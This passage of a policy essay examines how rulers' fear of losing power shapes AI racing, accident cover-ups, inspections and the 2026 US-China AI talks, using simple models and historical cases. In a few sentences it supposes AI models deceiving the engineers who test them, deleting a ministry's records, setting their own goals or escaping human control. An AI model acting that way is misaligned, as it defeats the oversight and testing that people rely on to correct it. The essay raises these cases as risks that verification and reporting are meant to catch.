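q ≥ (1 + r) / (2 + r)

A has to be 75% sure that B is holding back if r is 2, and 90% sure if r is 8. But mutual restraint remains stable however large r becomes, whereas a political benefit above 1 makes it unstable. A frightened ruler can hold back if he has good enough evidence that his rival is doing the same, but one who gains from racing itself will race even with perfect evidence, unless someone compensates him.

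Autocrats can find reasons for this fear in American writing. Katzke and Futerman quote two prominent examples from 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance over those who don't". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority", and hoped for an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving the democracies without a serious rival. A leader in Beijing is likely to remember it as the year a ruling communist party lost power. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence.

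People who favour a democratic lead see it as a defence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that dictators have always needed educated workers, who may demand rights, and capable soldiers, who may turn on them. AI could replace some of both and make dictatorship more durable. They also expect governments that punish bad news to have more accidents, citing the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. They think a clear lead would give democracies time to be careful. To change who is ahead without speeding up AI development worldwide, they propose a coalition that shares safety research, reports accidents and helps its members build data centres quickly.

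Katzke and Futerman reply that a lead large enough to be decisive would invite an attack. If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, Beijing might strike American data centres or chip factories before anyone finished building it. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because China would keep pace if it could steal the research and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't. Katzke and Futerman's evidence on how Beijing would react is indirect and includes Chinese strategists' writings on the value of mutual vulnerability and a war game in which states that were behind regularly attacked.

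They also doubt that winning the race would protect democracy. A company or agency that controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of its own country, which would make a coup much easier. An authoritarian ruler would face this danger too, since whoever ran the system for him would become the most powerful insider in the country. A ruler who understood this might be more cautious than either side of the debate expects.

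Arguments about racing depend heavily on the assumption that the first superintelligence would overpower every army. Katzke and Futerman adopt it only because supporters of racing do, and they accept that gradual progress would let other states keep up. China's lag of three to eight months seems more consistent with gradual progress. But if AI began to improve itself very quickly, a lead of a few months could be enough to secure that dominance.

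Treating the survival of the state as governments' goal understates how many of them have something to fear. American AI could leave China's borders and people unharmed and still weaken the Communist Party's rule, for instance by helping citizens get around censorship. Party leaders might see this as a mortal threat, even if most Chinese people did not.

*Racing to the Precipice* partly supports both sides. With public information, the leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the rival's enmity. A wider lead therefore makes the leader more careful, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect. But greater enmity lowers the leader's safety, because it tempts the runner-up to gamble. If the democracies lead by 0.3 and their rival's enmity is 0.5, their safety is 0.6. If they extend the lead to 0.4 but convince the rival that they mean to overthrow it, raising its enmity to 1, their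 safety falls to 0.4 and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 60% despite the wider lead.

A coalition could try to take the lead in AI without making enemies of autocrats by promising never to use AI to overthrow a foreign government. Autocrats would have good reason to doubt this promise, because nobody could enforce it once the coalition's lead was decisive. Voters in Robinson and Torvik's model distrust a politician's promise of cash for the same reason.

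## Effects on safety rules and agreements

Governments find promises about AI easier to believe if they can check them. A government that fears losing power may not want foreigners, journalists or even its own ministries to learn what went wrong in a laboratory or data centre. But rulers who want control at home may also want tight control over AI, so regime security could weaken or strengthen safety rules.

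### Accidents that embarrass the leadership

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. Officials waited about 36 hours before evacuating Pripyat, the town beside it. They told the public nothing until the evening of April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The May Day parade went ahead in Kyiv, about 100 kilometres away.

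Secrecy may also have contributed to the Chernobyl accident. In 1975 a reactor of the same type near Leningrad suffered a partial meltdown, and tests at another plant in 1983 showed that the control rods, which should stop the reaction, could briefly speed it up. The operators had no clear warning of this when they pressed the shutdown button. In August 1986, Soviet experts told foreign colleagues that the operators were mainly to blame. The reactor had grown out of a military programme and its designers had reputations to defend, so protecting the leadership was not the only motive for secrecy.

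China's high-speed railways were a national showpiece when one train ran into another near Wenzhou on July 23, 2011, killing 40 people. Within a day, workers broke up and buried part of the wreck. The railway ministry's spokesman said this was to firm up muddy ground for the rescue equipment, but few people believed him. Angry posts spread on the social network Weibo faster than censors could delete them. Five days after the crash, Premier Wen Jiabao visited the site and promised an open investigation. The official report that December blamed badly designed signalling equipment and poor management, and 54 officials faced punishment.

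Publicity forced a correction after the Wenzhou train crash, but an AI accident might have far fewer witnesses. If a model deletes a ministry's records or deceives the engineers testing it, perhaps a dozen people would know, and all of them may work for the state.

### Cover-ups in democracies and companies

Elected governments also hide information about accidents. After a fire at Britain's Windscale reactor in 1957, officials banned the sale of milk from nearby farms, so the public knew about the accident. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report on its causes, fearing it would harm nuclear cooperation with the United States. The report came out 30 years later.

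Private companies have done the same. Three reactors melted down at Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011, but their owner, TEPCO, did not admit it until May. An inquiry later found that TEPCO's president had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown". In a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived regulators about a flight-control system on the 737 MAX. Two of these planes had crashed, killing 346 people.

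These cases suggest that the wish to hide accidents is common everywhere, and that regimes differ more in how hard it is to hide them. Japan's parliament set up an independent inquiry into Fukushima, and American prosecutors could demand Boeing's internal messages, although investigators were too late to save the passengers on the second plane. The cases probably understate the difference between regimes, because they cannot include accidents that dictatorships successfully hid.

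Economic statistics allow a broader comparison, because researchers can check reported growth against satellite images of a country's lights at night. Luis Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, found that the same increase in light corresponds to more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies exaggerate their growth by as much as 35%. Growth figures differ from accident reports, but both can embarrass a government.

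Company secrecy matters at least as much as state secrecy for frontier AI, because private companies build most of the leading models. Chatham House points out that developers have commercial reasons to withhold information about their systems, and that regulators often lack the staff and computers to find out for themselves. Whistleblower protection laws can help in countries with independent courts, but elsewhere an engineer who reports a failure also has to worry about whether the report will embarrass an official.

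### Safety as obedience

"Safety" can also come to mean that a model produces no criticism of the government. China's required tests, for example, check whether chatbots give acceptable political answers. A model can pass such a test and still help someone design a weapon, or mislead the people who operate it. Developers have limited time and staff for testing, so screening for forbidden topics can displace work on these dangers.

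The two kinds of safety partly overlap. Developers use similar methods to train models to refuse questions about uprisings and questions about nerve gas. Chinese regulators also warn about models that escape human control, so political censorship is not their only concern. Elected governments also try to influence models' politics. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality.

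The ambiguity causes more trouble in agreements between countries. Two governments could both promise "safe" models, with one meaning models that don't help hackers and the other meaning models that don't help dissidents. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump in September 2026 that their countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. A list of specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, would leave less room for misunderstanding.

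### What inspectors might see

Inspections could show what a government is doing, but few governments accept them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors need enough access to detect cheating, but the same access may reveal the inspected state's weaknesses, which the other side can exploit in a war, an arms race or a coup.

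In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon and the other offers it rewards for not doing so. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state keeps the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect one that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, which includes both chances because a finished weapon becomes known and ends the deal, just as detection does.

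Suppose that λ is 0.2, S is 10, G is 35 and k is 1. The right side is then 6, and the deal holds only if monitors would detect at least half of unfinished attempts. If satellites and spies would detect only 20%, the state has to admit inspectors. But if any inspection that detects more than 30% would also reveal enough about the ruler's guards to make a coup attractive to the other side, no level of inspection is both effective enough for the deal and safe for the ruler. If inspections were safe up to a detection rate of 70%, any rate between 50% and 70% would work.

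Coe and Vaynman find that without the trade-off, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because the state can become more transparent until cheating is no longer worthwhile. Distrust alone therefore does not explain why arms control is rare.

Iraq is their clearest example of regime security obstructing arms inspections. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The office in charge of hiding the programmes also ran his personal security, so inspecting it would have revealed how to reach him. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. Most of the obstructed visits were to sites like these. His fears were justified, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials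 discuss whether inspections would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took his resistance as proof that he had weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off, but that conclusion may be too strong. The United States made Saddam's removal official policy in 1998, and Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. The United States might have invaded even a fully open Iraq, or Iraq might have cheated later.

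Democracies have refused inspections too. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its air and land forces partly because, as the head of its navy put it, they would have revealed the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did agree to limit large warships, because spies could see a battleship under construction without inspections.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a way to check a ban on medium-range missiles while limiting what inspectors could see. The Americans had first proposed inspections at any place and any time, then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. The final treaty allowed narrower access. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the building was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

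The computers in an AI data centre may run secret military software, and in an autocracy they may also hold domestic security secrets, such as the police's face database or a list of banned phrases. Chatham House thinks that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, the numbers from training that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so an American company would probably object just as strongly.

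### How control at home could help

A dictator's fear of losing power gives him a personal reason to pay for research that prevents AI systems from inventing their own goals. He wants machines he can control, and nobody in his circle benefits from a system that sets its own goals. But a perfectly obedient system that is safe for him may be dangerous for everyone else, especially if it replaces soldiers who might have refused his orders.

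Centralized governments can also stop a project quickly. After the Wenzhou crash, Beijing lowered train speeds and suspended approvals for new lines within weeks, without waiting for courts or legislators. But elected governments can act fast too. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an Australian Institute of International Affairs essay on pausing AI, reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, which Anthropic could do only by switching them off for everyone. Authoritarian governments therefore have a smaller speed advantage than people often assume, and they can use it only if someone tells the leadership about a problem.

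A government may also support safety rules because writing them raises its standing abroad. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to stay under human control and for all countries to have an equal right to develop it. It also opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs and social systems. This protection is particularly valuable to a ruling party that fears foreign ideas, though any government might want it. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai.

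Other countries have shown interest in China's offer. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at its July 2026 conference in Shanghai. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China has also courted other countries with open-source AI. These proposals place little burden on China, because none of them lets a foreigner inspect a Chinese laboratory. They could still become useful if other governments quote them back at China after an accident. For instance, Xi's repeated calls for human control would make it awkward for China to refuse a rule requiring it.

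### Why some rulers gave up the bomb

Nuclear weapons provide a longer record of why rulers restrain themselves. Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) compared countries in East Asia and the Middle East and traced their nuclear choices to how their leaders stayed in power. Leaders who relied on exports and foreign investment had reason to avoid the bomb, because sanctions and alarmed neighbours would damage the growth that kept their supporters loyal. Those who relied on closed economies, state industries and nationalism had less to lose and could use the bomb as a symbol.

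Japan fits the first description, and North Korea and Saddam's Iraq fit the second. Egypt changed over time. Under Gamal Abdel Nasser, who favoured state industry, it explored nuclear weapons. His successor, Anwar Sadat, opened the economy to foreign investors, and Egypt ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981.

South Korea and Taiwan fit Solingen's theory less well, because both had secret nuclear weapons programmes in the 1970s while their economies depended on exports. The United States pressed both to stop and protected them from attack. That protection could explain their restraint without the theory. A defender of the theory could answer that American pressure worked because both governments needed American customers and loans.

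The lesson from nuclear weapons applies only partly to AI. Nuclear weapons bring in no income, so a leader who depends on trade loses little by giving them up. The same leader may want more AI because it could bring economic growth. He has a better reason to accept safety rules if they come with something he needs, as when the UAE cut its AI ties with China to get American chips.

Libya is a test case for whether a ruler can trust such a bargain. Muammar Gaddafi had spent decades under sanctions, and his nuclear programme had made little progress. In March 2003 his government began secret talks with Britain and the United States. That October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for his uranium-enrichment centrifuges. In December he announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States flew much of the nuclear equipment to Tennessee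 and, in 2004, lifted most of its sanctions.

In 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, NATO bombed his forces, and rebels killed him in October. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to attack. Other rulers could easily draw the same conclusion, but Gaddafi had never come close to having a bomb, so keeping his nuclear programme might not have deterred anyone. Disarming also brought him seven years of trade and diplomatic visits. He did not get, and probably could not have got, a promise that foreigners would stand aside if his own people rebelled.

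Compensation for holding back on AI would raise the same doubt, because the countries paying it could later turn on the ruler. A pause in training is easier to reverse than Libya's disarmament, since the chips stay where they are. This makes a pause less frightening for the ruler but also less reassuring to his rivals.

### Promises on paper and promises on television

The United States and China spent much of 2026 talking about AI, but little of what they agreed on is in writing. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Relying on one side's account of the visit is risky. The White House announced agreements on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not confirm, according to the Arms Control Association's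 *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced the clearest written result. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

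The White House published almost the same sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the Chinese ones. The American version calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The matching texts are good evidence that both governments meant to commit to the dialogue and the channel. But they are not a treaty, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

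On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

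Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi asked for coordination on safety and for AI to stay under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

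Bessent described the most specific promise in a CNBC interview the next day, saying both presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which could exclude many decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the promise would work. A narrower promise from November 2024 is better documented. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts.

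Regime security does not explain this vagueness well, because Washington was at least as reluctant as Beijing to accept rules. Trump had said in September that he did not want new guardrails to threaten the American lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Chatham House expects serious rules only after a crisis makes inaction worse than cooperation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least specify what the military promise covers.

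### Commitments an insecure government could keep

An insecure government is most likely to keep a commitment that reveals little about its weaknesses, or that it would be caught breaking. The four kinds of commitment under discussion differ greatly in both respects:

| Commitment | What outsiders learn | How they could detect a breach | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | What leaders choose to report | Effects of the accident abroad | Good for accidents that cross borders |
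| Tests the government runs itself | Results it chooses to share | Their own tests of released models | Good for released models, poor for secret ones |
| Chip counts | Size and location of data centres | Satellite images, power use, sales records | Fair for large sites |
| On-site inspection | What the computers are doing, and perhaps nearby secrets | Inspectors' own findings | Poor, except with narrow access to civilian sites |

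A hotline asks the least of a frightened government. Suppose that admitting an accident costs a government a, that being caught hiding it costs c, and that outsiders have a chance q of finding out anyway. Admitting it is then the better choice if

q > a / c

If admitting an accident does a government 2 units of harm and a failed cover-up does 10, the government is better off reporting any accident that outsiders have more than a 20% chance of discovering. A confidential channel reduces the harm of admission because the public doesn't hear of it. If that harm falls to 0.5 units, the threshold drops to 5%. Secrecy between governments can therefore lead to more honest reporting, though the people in danger may be the last to learn of an accident.

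After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union and other countries took only five months to agree on a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents that could affect another state. Fallout drifts across borders, so governments can rarely hide such an accident. An AI agent that breaks into foreign computers would also leave evidence abroad, but one that fails inside a ministry would not.

Leaders can report only what their officials tell them, and a call to another government works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel run by engineers who talk every month might hold up better during a dispute than one between ministers who talk only in emergencies.

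A government can easily promise to test its own AI models, but the results may be unreliable. In 2016 officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton into air-quality monitors to improve the readings. Volkswagen similarly programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, which came to light after outside researchers measured the exhaust on the road. Foreign laboratories can likewise retest any model that its developer releases, but if a security service keeps a model secret, outsiders have to take the government's word that it was properly tested.

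Other countries can estimate a state's computing power without its permission, because large data centres are visible from space and use enormous amounts of electricity. Smaller sites and smuggled chips are harder to find. An exact count of chips would need the owner's help, and a government that has announced five gigawatts of capacity but runs only 200 megawatts may refuse because the count would reveal the shortfall. A count also doesn't show how the chips are used, and the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a bank's chatbot.

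Only an inspection could show what the chips are doing, and allowing inspections is the hardest commitment for an insecure government to keep. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty suggests that inspectors should ask for as little access as possible. A device that detected very large training runs without reading the data or copying the model would threaten a ruler much less than an engineer who could log in to the computers. Both sides would have to be satisfied that nobody had tampered with the device.

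An agreement could also limit inspections to commercial data centres, much as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran concentrated on reactors and enrichment plants and largely kept inspectors away from military bases. China already lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some civilian nuclear sites. A government could evade inspection by training a model at a military site, but a very large data centre there would still be visible from space.

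Human control of weapons doesn't fit neatly into any of these types. The Australian Institute's essay argues that armies benefit from it whatever their enemies do, because a system that escalates without permission endangers its own side first. This is convincing for nuclear missiles, where a ruler who fears a coup has another reason to insist on giving the order himself. It is less convincing for drones that must react within seconds. The argument may also fail when the target is a crowd at home. Rulers have fallen because soldiers refused to shoot, and a ruler who remembers this might prefer a weapon that doesn't need a soldier's consent. The promise Bessent described concerns military decisions, and nothing he said would stop a police force from buying such a weapon.
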